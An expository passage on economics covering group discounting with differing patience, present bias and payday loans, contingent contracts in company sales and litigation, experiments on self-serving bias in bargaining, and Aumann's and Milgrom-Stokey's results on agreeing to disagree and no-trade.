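Partners who differ in patience also have to decide which investments to make together. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, showed that a group dividing its income efficiently over time should discount at a weighted average of its members' rates. Each member's weight is proportional to their tolerance for changes in consumption, just as in Wilson's theory of syndicates each member's share of a risk is proportional to their risk tolerance.

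The weights usually change, because an efficient plan shifts consumption over time from the impatient members to the patient ones. People generally tolerate larger changes in consumption when they consume more, so the patient members' weight grows. The group's discount rate is therefore lower for more distant dates, even if each member's rate is constant.

Gollier and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two people who discount at 20% and 5%. Both have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.1, so they hardly mind changes in consumption. The group's discount rate stays near 20% for about the first five years, falls below 12.5% just after the ninth, and is close to 5% by the fifteenth. With a more typical coefficient of 2, their formula gives a gentler decline, from 15% at the start to about 8% after thirty years.

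The partners should therefore judge a project that pays next year mainly by the impatient member's standards, since that member will consume most of the proceeds, and one that pays in thirty years mainly by the patient member's. This assumes that they can divide the proceeds as they like and keep to the plan. People's discount rates may differ widely. Gollier and Zeckhauser cite a study by Warner and Pleeter in which individual rates ranged from 0 to 70% a year.

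### Impatience that its holder regrets

A group's discount rate can be lower for payoffs further in the future even if each member's preferences stay consistent over time. When one person discounts this way, the plans they make at different times can conflict. A common form is present bias, in which a person gives extra weight to whatever happens now compared with everything later.

Suppose Tom values any future payoff at 80% of its amount, however far off it is. He will sell $100 due in two years for anything over $80 paid today. If Vera had asked him a year ago to commit to the same sale, he would have refused any price below $100, because both the payment and the $100 were then in the future. A sale at $85 is therefore a joint gain by Tom's current preferences, though he would have considered it a loss a year ago.

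One way to detect this is to ask whether Tom would agree now to make the same trade a year from now. A person with a constant discount rate of 25% would agree. But someone with a temporary need for cash might refuse, so a refusal does not prove that selling now is a mistake.

The danger is greatest for people who do not foresee their own impatience. *Exploiting naïvete about self-control in the credit market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) examines how lenders compete for such borrowers. The lenders offer cheap credit to those who repay quickly and impose large penalties for delay. Naive borrowers expect to repay on time, so they borrow too much. They then delay, pay the penalties and suffer large losses. The contract resembles a bet on the borrower's future behaviour, which the lender predicts better than the borrower does.

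Payday loans are small loans that usually fall due on the borrower's next payday. A typical one costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, or 391% a year. Survey evidence suggests that many borrowers foresee that they will borrow again. For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,205 customers of a lender in Indiana. On average, the customers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70%, and 74% of a comparison group did so. However, the least experienced quarter underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points.

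The customers also wanted help with self-control. Allcott and colleagues offered some of them $100 for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks. On average, borrowers valued this offer 30% more than they would have if they were risk-neutral and had no present bias. Allcott and colleagues estimate that borrowers value future payoffs 74% to 83% as much as present ones. In the researchers' model, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off, because most anticipate what the loan will cost. Limits on repeated borrowing help under some assumptions, by speeding up repayment.

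Longer contracts may reduce the harm from present bias. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting With Time-Inconsistent Agents*, found that the loss disappears as the contract grows longer, even if borrowers are naive about their bias. The result fails if lenders cannot tell how present-biased a borrower is or cannot stop the borrower from dealing with other lenders.

A borrower who accepts penalties for delaying repayment is not necessarily making a mistake. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers who have consistent preferences but whose patience varies unpredictably, in ways lenders cannot observe. Competing lenders still offer contracts that give worse terms to those who choose to spend early. If borrowers judge their own future patience correctly, a regulator who knows no more than the lenders cannot improve on these contracts.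 If borrowers overestimate it, the contracts give too much weight to the patient people they expect to become, and push too much of their spending into the future.

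## Turning a disagreement about the future into a contract

A disagreement about the future can block a sale that would benefit both sides. Suppose the value of a small company depends on whether regulators approve its only drug. The company is worth $100 million to its owner with approval and $20 million without it. A larger firm could run the company more cheaply, so it is worth $10 million more to that firm in either case. A sale would therefore create $10 million of value.

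The seller puts the chance of approval at 80%, and the buyer puts it at 30%. If neither minds risk, the seller values the company at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = $84 million and will not sell for less. The buyer values it at 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 30 = $54 million and will not pay more, so no fixed price is acceptable to both.

A contingent contract can let the sale go ahead despite the disagreement. If the buyer pays $25 million now and another $80 million on approval, the seller receives $105 million in total with approval and $25 million without it. Each side is $5 million better off than with no sale, whether or not the drug is approved, so neither has to persuade the other about the drug.

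The parties can also use the contract to bet on their disagreement. Suppose they set the price at $115 million with approval and $15 million without it. The seller then gains $15 million if the drug succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, an expected gain of $11 million by the seller's probabilities. The buyer loses $5 million if it succeeds and gains $15 million if it fails, an expected gain of $9 million by the buyer's. Together they expect to gain $20 million, although the sale still creates only $10 million.

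The other $10 million comes from a pure bet. Compared with the prices of $105 million and $25 million, the buyer pays $10 million more on approval and $10 million less otherwise. The seller expects to gain $6 million from this change and the buyer expects to gain $4 million. If the correct chance of approval is 60%, the buyer loses an average of $2 million to the seller. Economists disagree about whether to count such a bet as a gain.

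### Why a fixed price is also a bet

A fixed price here would make each party bet against its own forecast. At $69 million, halfway between their limits, the seller, who expects the drug to succeed, would lose $31 million if it did and gain $49 million if it failed. The buyer, who expects failure, would take the other side of that bet. Each would expect to lose $15 million.

Setting a higher price if approval comes and a lower price if it doesn't shrinks this unwanted bet. As the gap between the two prices widens, the bet disappears and then reverses direction. All figures are in millions of dollars.

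| Price with approval | Price without | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 69 | −15 | −15 | −30 |
| 100 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 105 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 115 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| 125 | 5 | 17 | 13 | 30 |

Each extra $1 million between the two prices adds $0.5 million to the sum, because the parties' probabilities differ by 50 percentage points. A deal becomes possible once the gap exceeds $60 million. But for both sides to benefit in every outcome, the price must lie between $100 million and $110 million with approval, and between $20 million and $30 million without it. The parties can still bargain within those ranges. For example, prices of $109 million and $29 million would give the seller nine-tenths of the value the sale creates.

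### How large a bet to make

If neither party minds risk, the table could go on indefinitely, because both would always prefer a wider gap. Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, make the same point about lawsuits. Optimistic, risk-neutral opponents would want to spread the possible payments as far apart as they could. In practice, caution, limited funds or laws against gambling would stop them.

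The effect of caution follows from Borch's condition for sharing risk. When the parties disagree, an efficient contract weights each one's marginal utility by that party's own probability, and so keeps this ratio the same in every state:

(seller's probability × seller's marginal utility) ÷ (buyer's probability × buyer's marginal utility)

With CARA utility, taking natural logarithms (ln) turns the condition into

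seller's amount ÷ seller's tolerance − buyer's amount ÷ buyer's tolerance = constant + ln(seller's probability ÷ buyer's probability)

Each dollar that the buyer pays the seller raises the left side by 1 ÷ seller's tolerance + 1 ÷ buyer's tolerance. The disagreement therefore adds a side payment in each state, from buyer to seller, of

ln(seller's probability ÷ buyer's probability) ÷ (1 ÷ seller's tolerance + 1 ÷ buyer's tolerance)

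A negative figure means the seller pays the buyer. Spier and Prescott (2019), in *Contracting on Litigation*, derive the same formula for a plaintiff and a defendant. As with risk sharing, adding a fixed payment does not change the size of the bet.

Suppose the seller and buyer each have a risk tolerance of $50 million. The formula multiplies the logarithm by $25 million. With approval, ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3) is 0.98, so the buyer pays the seller an extra $24.5 million. Without approval, ln(0.2 ÷ 0.7) is −1.25, so the seller pays the buyer $31.3 million. The bet widens the gap between the two prices by about $56 million.

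The parties also have a risk to share. The company's value to the buyer swings by $80 million, and two equally cautious parties who agreed about the drug would each take half of that. The price gap would then be $40 million. The best gap by the parties' own estimates is the sum of the two parts:

| Risk tolerance of each party | Gap from sharing risk | Gap from betting | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
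| $20 million | $40 million | $22 million | $62 million |
| $36 million | $40 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| $50 million | $40 million | $56 million | $96 million |
| $100 million | $40 million | $112 million | $152 million |

At a tolerance of $36 million, the wish to bet exactly offsets the wish to insure the seller, and the parties choose a gap of $80 million, the same as in the contract that pays $105 million or $25 million. An outsider who saw only the contract could not tell whether the parties were avoiding a bet or balancing one against insurance.

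Caution also makes betting much less attractive. With risk tolerances of $50 million, the best gap is between prices of $115 million and $19 million. Those prices are worth about $5.5 million to each party, compared with $5 million at prices of $105 million and $25 million. Risk-neutral parties would have expected a combined gain of $18 million from the same contract.

When one party is much more cautious than the other, the more cautious party largely determines the size of the bet. Suppose the seller is a founder with a risk tolerance of $10 million and the buyer is risk-neutral. The buyer should take all the risk that the two would share if they agreed about the future, and the bet leaves a price gap of only $22 million. This founder would also accept any fixed price above about $36 million, well below the buyer's limit of $54 million, so the founder's caution alone would have ended the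 impasse.

Extreme confidence makes the bet larger. If the seller put the chance of approval at 99% instead of 80%, the bet between two parties with tolerances of $50 million would grow from $56 million to about $136 million. If one were certain of approval and the other certain of rejection, the formula would put no limit on the size of the bet.

### Contracts on the outcome of a trial

In the drug example, the contingent price makes a valuable deal possible. In a lawsuit, a fixed settlement usually creates the value, because it avoids the cost and risk of a trial. A contingent contract can make the trial more attractive, and so make the parties less likely to settle.

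A common form is the high-low agreement, which sets a minimum and a maximum payment to the plaintiff, whatever the court awards. Prescott and colleagues describe a 2004 case in which a truck driver crashed into a pickup driven by Delbert Sanders. The defendants offered $500,000 and Sanders demanded $1.3 million. They agreed on a floor of $300,000 and a ceiling of $1.5 million, then went to trial. The jury awarded $5.25 million, so Sanders received $1.5 million.

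Other litigants agree in advance to split any award by percentage. In one case that Spier and Prescott cite, a 75%/25% split cut a $125,000 verdict to just under $94,000.

Merging companies use limits much like those in a high-low agreement. When First Union bid for BancFlorida in 1994, it offered 0.669 of a First Union share for each BancFlorida share if First Union's share price stayed between $41.875 and $44.875. BancFlorida shareholders would receive stock worth $28 per share if the price was below that range and $30 if it was above. Prescott and colleagues suggest that such terms let the two sides speculate on the buyer's share price without exposing cautious shareholders to too much risk.

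To work out how contingent contracts affect the decision to settle, Spier and Prescott model a plaintiff and a defendant who know each other's forecasts but do not change their own. Each thinks the award follows a normal distribution, with the same variance but a different average. With CARA utility, the contract they prefer combines a fixed payment with a percentage of the award, equal to

(plaintiff's forecast − defendant's forecast) ÷ (sum of their risk aversions × variance of the award)

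In one of their examples, the plaintiff expects $90,000 and the defendant expects to pay $50,000. The standard deviation is $20,000, and each side has a risk tolerance of $10,000. The formula gives 50%.

Without a contingent contract, these parties would settle. Between them, they expect to gain $40,000 from their disagreement by going to trial, but the risk would cost them the same amount, before legal fees. The contract halves the amount at stake, which reduces their expected gain to $20,000 but cuts the cost of the risk by three-quarters, to $10,000. A trial now looks worthwhile if their legal fees total less than $10,000.

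Suppose the trial costs $8,000. The parties go to trial and believe they have gained $2,000 between them. But the gain from their disagreement disappears if we apply the same forecast to both parties. They are then $18,000 worse off than if they had settled, because they have spent $8,000 on the trial and borne a risk that costs them $10,000.

The contract is more useful in a case that would go to trial anyway. If the plaintiff expects $110,000 instead of $90,000 and the trial costs $15,000, the parties will not settle whether or not they sign a contract. A contract for 75% of the award reduces the cost of the risk from $40,000 to $22,500.

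Litigants who tolerate more risk may want to raise the stakes. If both parties in the original example had a risk tolerance of $30,000, they would choose 150% of the award, and the plaintiff would make a fixed payment to the defendant for the chance to collect more than the court ordered. When the plaintiff expects a lower award than the defendant does, the formula gives a negative percentage, so the plaintiff would receive less after a larger award. Spier and Prescott expect such contracts to be rare because they would reward both sides for sabotaging their own cases.

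In the modeled cases, contingent contracts never increase the settlement rate and generally reduce it, which raises the total cost of litigation. Outside investors can reduce the settlement rate further. For instance, a litigation funder may buy part of the plaintiff's claim while an insurer takes on part of the defendant's liability. If investors in the original example expect an award of $80,000, the plaintiff keeps 25% of the award and the defendant remains liable for 75%. The parties will then go to trial at any cost up to $12,500.

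The cost of the risk that the two litigants bear also rises, from $10,000 to $12,500, even though the investors are risk-neutral and could take on all of that risk. Each litigant keeps a stake to bet against the investors' forecast.

These results treat the cost of a trial as fixed, but litigants can decide how much to spend on lawyers and experts. In a second model, Prescott and colleagues let two risk-neutral sides spend money to improve their chances. The sides' spending is proportional to the square of the difference between the high and low awards, so a contract that halves this difference cuts spending by three-quarters. High-low agreements could therefore make each trial cheaper even if they lead to more trials.

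### Evidence from lawsuits

Records from New York's summary jury trial programme fit the prediction that contingent contracts discourage settlement. Spier and Prescott report that more than 80% of over 2,700 cases in the programme had high-low agreements, and that cases with these agreements were significantly less likely to settle. They warn that this does not show the agreements discouraged settlement, since litigants who expect a trial have more need for one.

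Prescott and colleagues also studied claims that a large American insurer closed between 2004 and early 2009. They found 246 high-low agreements, with an average floor of about $44,000 and an average ceiling of about $161,000. The model predicts more of these agreements when the outcome is hard to predict, which the researchers measured by changes in the amount the insurer set aside for each claim. Among claims with high expected legal costs, the odds of discussing or signing a high-low agreement, rather than going to trial without such talks, were more than four times higher if the claim was unusually volatile.

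This evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not observe the litigants' beliefs or attitudes to risk. A high-low agreement need not commit anyone to a trial. The parties settled 147 of the 246 claims after signing one, and the other 99 went to trial or arbitration. About two-thirds of those 99 ended with a payment between the floor and the ceiling, so the limits often had no effect on the final amount.

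Prescott and Spier (2016) argue in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement* that parties can make many smaller agreements that fall between settlement and trial, rather than having to choose one or the other. As the law review site Jotwell summarises their definition, an agreement counts as a settlement if it reduces legal costs, limits losses from risk or raises the parties' expected returns, even if the case continues.

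### The case for contingent contracts in business

Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommend contingent contracts to managers in *Betting on the Future* (Harvard Business Review, 1999). They argue that managers often ignore or reject these contracts when a fixed deal would be riskier. They list six benefits: contingent contracts make a difference of opinion the basis of an agreement, cancel out negotiators' biases, reduce the effect of unequal information, expose deceit, share risk, and motivate people to keep their promises.

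These benefits do not all come from the same contract. At prices of $105 million and $25 million, an overconfident seller does no worse than a realistic one, because the gain is $5 million in either outcome. At prices of $115 million and $15 million, the gain depends on the outcome, so overconfidence can be expensive. On average, the bet transfers money from the party with the worse forecast to the other, and it does not cancel their biases.

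The safer contract also removes a reason to exaggerate. A seller who privately puts the chance of approval at 30% would accept a fixed price of $44 million, but might hold out for more by claiming the chance was 80%. That claim doesn't help the seller if the price depends on the regulators' decision. But the buyer also can't use this contract to detect a liar, because a liar gains $5 million just as an honest seller does.

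Exposing deceit requires a large bet. The Program on Negotiation suggests that truthful people should be happy to accept a contingent contract, perhaps after adjusting it slightly. But even the dishonest seller would expect to gain $1 million at prices of $115 million and $15 million. At $125 million and $5 million, that seller would expect to lose $3 million and should refuse, while an honest, risk-neutral seller would expect to gain $17 million. However, a refusal may be a sign of caution instead of dishonesty. An honest seller with a risk tolerance of $50 million would also refuse, because the contract is worth about $1 million less to them than keeping the company.

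Contingent terms do not always reduce risk. If the price is $105 million in one outcome and $25 million in the other, the seller faces the same $80 million swing as before the sale, which a fixed price would have removed. Some contingent terms serve only as insurance. The Program on Negotiation gives the example of a town that asks its fuel-oil supplier to limit annual price increases to 10% in return for agreed delivery dates and amounts.

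The effect on motivation depends on who controls the outcome. An extra $80 million on approval is a strong incentive for a seller who still runs the drug trials. If the buyer takes over, it gains $5 million whether the drug succeeds or fails, so it has no financial reason to work for approval. At prices of $115 million and $15 million, the buyer would profit from failure.

Lawrence Susskind adds that contingent contracts can reduce later disputes, because the parties have already agreed on what to do if a surprise occurs. The Program on Negotiation recommends that the parties describe the future each side expects, negotiate terms for each scenario, and put both sets in the contract.

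Economists usually explain payments tied to performance as a way to encourage effort that an employer cannot observe. In *Speculative Contracts*, Eliaz and Spiegler instead treat them as bets between people with different prior beliefs. An employer might offer workers a choice between a fixed wage and a share of profits to learn how optimistic they are. A worker who overestimates the firm's prospects may accept a profit share that costs the employer less than the wage.

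## Whether negotiators use contingent contracts in experiments

Negotiation teachers make strong claims for contingent contracts. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School teaches that negotiators often reach an impasse because they predict different futures, and that betting on the difference may work better than persuasion. O'Reilly's *Truth 32. Contingent agreements*, a chapter of a popular book by the negotiation researcher Leigh Thompson, calls these contracts the "Ferraris" of deals. Experiments reasonably support the idea that biased forecasts can block agreement. They offer much less evidence that contingent contracts prevent impasse, because in the best-known studies bargainers could offer only fixed amounts.

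### Forecasts that favour one's own side

In one series of experiments, two students play the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both read the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas case, and they have 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes each submits a sealed bid, and they settle at the midpoint if the bids overlap. If not, each pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again, up to a total of $25,000 each. If they never agree, the plaintiff receives $30,560, which a judge awarded after reading the same file. The students do not know this amount.

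*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which students bargained as plaintiffs or defendants. Before bargaining, each student privately predicted the judge's award and earned a reward for a close guess. Both sides had the same information, yet plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Psychologists call this a self-serving bias, meaning that people interpret evidence in favour of their own side.

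Pairs whose predictions differ more are less likely to settle, but the bias may not be the cause, since stubborn people might both make extreme predictions and refuse to compromise. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) therefore varied when students learned their roles. 94% of pairs settled when the students learned their roles after reading the file and making their predictions, compared with 72% when they knew their roles from the start. Autor (2006) points out in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for how differently the two students saw the case.

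The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when students knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller. Given the new data, their statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still consider the replication successful, partly because self-serving judgments about the legal arguments explained all of the effect they found.

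The bias can be reduced directly. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 MBA students bargained over the same case for points towards their grades. The researchers told half the pairs that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked each student in those pairs to list theirs.

| | Control group | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
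| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Merely telling students about the bias had made no difference in earlier work. The students expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that students who listed their weaknesses may have taken the instructions as a cue for how to behave.

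This remedy brings the parties' forecasts closer together, which a contingent contract does not do. If their disagreement comes from bias, correcting the bias first also keeps them from making a bet that one of them would regret.

### Disagreements that a contingent contract cannot resolve

In the experiment with the list of weaknesses, the average gap between predictions was $6,562 among pairs that settled and $41,800 among pairs that did not. Even the larger gap left room for a deal at the start. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of $61,800 and the defendant expects $20,000. With fees of $25,000 each, the plaintiff expects to end up with $36,800, and the defendant expects to pay $45,000 in total. If neither minds risk, any immediate settlement between those figures suits both. But after one failed round, settling would save them only $40,000 in combined fees, which is less than the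 gap, so no price would suit both. A student who holds out for one round can therefore lose the deal.

Students also disagreed about what was fair. In a 1993 study of the same case, Loewenstein and colleagues found that the settlement plaintiffs considered fair was on average $17,709 higher than the one defendants did. This difference predicted impasse slightly better than the difference in forecasts did, and the level of legal fees had no significant effect. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) similarly found that larger biases about fairness went with longer strikes in simulated labour disputes. A contract that depends on a judge's ruling can get around a disagreement about what the judge will decide, but it does little for a plaintiff who feels entitled to more than any judge would award.

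These pairs could bid only fixed amounts, so none of them could sign such a contract. An obvious one would have been to accept the judge's figure immediately. Because the judge had already ruled, this would have saved all $50,000 in fees without the two sides having to agree on a forecast. Real litigants usually have to pay for a trial to learn what a court would award.

People other than business students also show the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, note that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving views of fairness in practising lawyers too. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study that found a similar bias about fairness among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. But negotiators in real disputes may exaggerate for tactical reasons, so bias is harder to identify there than in private predictions rewarded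 for accuracy.

### Overconfidence and caution

Bargainers may also overestimate what they have contributed. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* (Colzani and Santos-Pinto, 2021) reports an experiment in which 190 people took either an easy or a hard general knowledge quiz. People tend to overestimate their rank on an easy quiz because they don't realise that everyone else found it easy too. The researchers then put the participants in pairs, and each pair had 39 Swiss francs to divide if its average rank was good and 20 francs if it was not. Each person learned whether they had done better or worse than their partner, but not by how much. Pairs that failed to agree within ten minutes received nothing.

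Bargaining failed in seven pairs (15%) after the easy quiz and in two (4%) after the hard one. All seven failures after the easy quiz were among pairs with only 20 francs to divide, 28% of which failed to agree. With so few failures, these percentages are rough estimates. Colzani and Santos-Pinto found that overconfident people felt entitled to a larger share whatever the amount, but made concessions more readily when there was more to divide.

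Optimism is hard to distinguish from a taste for risk. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, gives an example in which a dispute pays $100 or $200 with equal probability. A risk-neutral person with accurate beliefs would settle for $150. A risk-averse person with the same beliefs, whose utility is the square root of their money, would settle for about $146. But if the risk-averse person put the chance of $200 at 54%, they would also require about $150 to settle.

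Dickinson therefore measured both caution and optimism. Participants made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, reported what they expected from a dispute, and bargained with the same partner for 15 rounds. The average participant was both cautious and optimistic. Optimists were significantly more likely to end up in a dispute. Caution had no significant effect on the dispute rate, though some evidence indicated that it led to worse terms. These results support making the result of an impasse less uncertain, to leave less room for optimism, whereas some specialists in dispute resolution have suggested making it more uncertain so that cautious people will settle.

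The size of the stakes also affects how much damage overconfidence does. Suppose a plaintiff thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, while the defendant thinks she has a 30% chance. If the winner takes the full $100,000, their estimates of the award differ by $40,000. If the court would award her $75,000 for a stronger case and $25,000 for a weaker one, their estimates differ by $20,000. Andreoni and Madoff (2007), in *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement*, showed in theory that overconfidence has a larger effect and settlement is less likely under winner-take-all rules than under rules that give judges discretion, and a laboratory experiment confirmed their model.

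### When negotiators write contingent contracts

In *It's a Bet!*, Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005) studied contingent agreements directly. They argued that negotiators are most likely to write one if they treat the negotiation as a problem to solve and thoroughly explore how to build on their differences. They expected this to depend on how much negotiators are concerned with their relationship with each other and with their accountability, or how far they must justify the result. They predicted that an imbalance between these concerns would make a contingent agreement less likely. For instance, someone who cares mainly about staying on good terms may split the difference to avoid an argument, while someone who worries only about a demanding boss may keep pushing for a better fixed price.

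Kray and colleagues varied relationships and accountability in two experiments. In the first, participants negotiated a deal with room for joint gain, and the researchers recorded whether they reached a contingent agreement and how much they gained together. The second used a written scenario to replicate and extend the findings. Both experiments supported the hypothesis.

These experiments show that the social setting affects whether people find a contingent contract. They do not show that such contracts prevent impasse, because the negotiators chose whether to use one, and people who think of a contingent contract may also be better at finding other gains. A direct test would give all pairs the same conflicting forecasts, let only a random half make contingent offers, and compare how many pairs in each half reached a deal.

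Such a test would need a task in which many pairs fail to agree without the contract. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021), in *Negotiation Impasses*, reviewed the tasks that researchers use to study impasse and found that these tasks push negotiators towards agreement. If 96% of pairs would settle anyway, as they did after the hard quiz, a contingent contract can prevent very few impasses.

The experimenters would also have to decide how to measure joint gain. If they scored deals by the parties' own forecasts, they would count every bet as a success, including the one in the drug company sale that added $10 million to the expected gains without creating any value.

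### Why people may miss or refuse these terms

To judge a contingent contract, a negotiator has to work out what it pays in each possible future, which many people find hard. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, survey failures of contingent thinking, in which people choose well when the problem directs their attention to each relevant possibility but not when they have to identify the possibilities themselves.

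In one example, a company is worth either $20 or $120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more to a buyer. The buyer can offer $20 or $120 without knowing the company's value, and the owner, played by a computer, sells if the offer covers that value. Offering $120 earns $60 on the $120 company and loses $90 on the $20 company, an average loss of $15. Offering $20 buys only the $20 company, for an average profit of $5.

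Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa found in 2019 that only about 20% of participants made the best offer, given their attitudes to risk. When asked to advise others, those who offered the high price tended to mention the possible $60 gain and overlook the $90 loss. The researchers then changed the problem so that both companies existed and the buyer's price applied to each. The share who chose correctly more than doubled, although the arithmetic was the same.

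Experience may not solve the problem. In an experiment by Esponda and Vespa, a participant and two computers vote on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of seven red and three blue balls. One computer always votes red and the other always votes for the true colour. The participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so the participant should vote blue. About 15% do. Around three-quarters vote correctly if they see the computers disagree before they vote, but only 20% do when they return to the original version. Explaining that the vote will count only if the computers disagree raises the figure to 54%.

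The participants in these experiments faced computers or lotteries, not other negotiators. If negotiators have the same difficulty, a seller who thinks only about rejection of the drug may refuse a good contingent price, and one who thinks only about approval may accept a bad one. The participants who bid too much for the company made the second kind of mistake. Writing out what each side would receive in every outcome might help negotiators avoid both.

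Negotiators who understand the terms may still refuse them, for example because they distrust the other side. In the drug example, the seller expects to gain $5 million from a price of $25 million now and another $80 million on approval. That gain disappears if the seller thinks there is an 8% chance that the buyer will find a way to avoid paying the $80 million.

Another possible reason is that people dislike being seen to gamble. At prices of $115 million and $15 million, a seller's manager would have to explain a $5 million loss to the owners if regulators rejected the drug. A fixed price is also a bet on the decision, but few people would describe it that way. The experiments above did not test either explanation. A negotiator may also refuse because the other side's eagerness to bet suggests that it has information the negotiator lacks.

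## Why an offer to bet is itself evidence

A person who is offered a bet can learn something about the event from the offer. Suppose Vera puts the chance of rain at 60%, and Tom offers to bet her at even odds that it will stay dry. If Tom is guessing, she should expect to gain. But he may have seen a better forecast, and a forecast of dry weather would give him a reason to make the offer. Vera should therefore lower her 60% before she answers. Under strict assumptions, this reasoning rules out every trade that rests only on private information.

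### Agreeing to disagree

A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before receiving private information, and a posterior is the probability they reach afterwards. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the two have different information.

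Aumann's illustration uses a coin that may be biased. Vera and Tom both start by thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Vera gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. Tom gets tails and puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half.

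If neither knows how often the other has tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough. Three heads and one tail would also lead Vera to report two-thirds, so Tom cannot tell how much evidence her figure is based on. But each revised figure gives the other person more information, and the theorem implies they will keep revising until they agree.

Vera and Tom can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as a version of Aumann's counterexample shows. Someone draws a card numbered 1, 2, 3 or 4. Vera learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Tom learns only whether it is a 4. Each estimates the chance that the card is a 1 or a 4. If it is a 1, Vera's answer is one-half and Tom's is one-third. Each can work out the other's answer, but Tom's is not common knowledge, because he thinks the card might be a 3, in which case Vera would be unsure whether he had seen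 a 4. If he announces his answer, he rules out a 4. Vera then repeats her one-half, which rules out a 3, and Tom moves to one-half too.

### How a bet unravels

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this reasoning to trade. One of their examples works as a bet on rain. There are five weather patterns, and Vera and Tom agree on how often each one brings rain:

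| Pattern | Rainy days per 100 days | Dry days per 100 days | What Vera sees | What Tom sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Tom will pay Vera $1 if it rains, and she will pay him $1 if it stays dry. Suppose today's pattern is 3. Vera knows only that it is 3 or 4, and 20 of the 30 days with those patterns are rainy, so she puts the chance of rain at 67%. Tom knows only that it is 2 or 3, and 20 of the 30 days with those patterns are dry, so he puts the chance of dry weather at 67%. If they reason no further, they will bet, and each will expect to gain 33 cents.

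Vera might then ask what Tom's acceptance tells her. On pattern 3 he would accept. On pattern 4 he would know only that it was 4 or 5, which makes dry weather 56% likely, so he would apparently accept then as well. His acceptance seems to tell her nothing. But she has not yet considered how Tom would reason about her:

1. On pattern 5, Vera knows that the chance of rain is only 20%, so she refuses.
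2. When Tom sees 4 or 5, he should realise that Vera will accept only on pattern 4, when the chance of rain is 75%. He refuses.
3. When Vera sees 3 or 4, she should realise that Tom will accept only on pattern 3, when the chance of rain is 50%. She expects to gain nothing.

Tom can reason the same way from the top of the table. He would refuse on pattern 1, so Vera should refuse when she sees 1 or 2. The bet can then go ahead only on pattern 3, and if both are even slightly cautious, neither will take it.

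### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey proved a general result for any number of traders and any way of trading. It has four premises:

- **Caution:** every trader is risk-averse or risk-neutral.
- **An efficient starting point:** before the private information arrives, no trade that depends on the outcome would benefit everyone.
- **A shared reading of the evidence:** the traders agree on how likely each combination of signals is, given each outcome. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs concordant.
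- **Common knowledge:** when the traders agree to a trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that each of them likes it at least as much as no trade.

The theorem also assumes that everyone updates their beliefs correctly. Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between the trade and no trade. If all are strictly risk-averse, they do not trade.

The proof compares the trade with an agreement made in advance. Suppose it is common knowledge that Vera and Tom both expect to gain from a trade. Then there must be some circumstance that both always recognise, and in which each expects to gain whatever else they have seen. Before receiving any private information, they could have agreed to trade whenever that circumstance arose. Both would have expected to gain from that agreement, which contradicts the assumption that their starting point was efficient.

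Private information can still change prices. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop cannot profit from it, because any attempt to trade reveals the report. The price adjusts, possibly without any sale, and every trader can then rely on the change in price and ignore their own report.

### What happens when a premise fails

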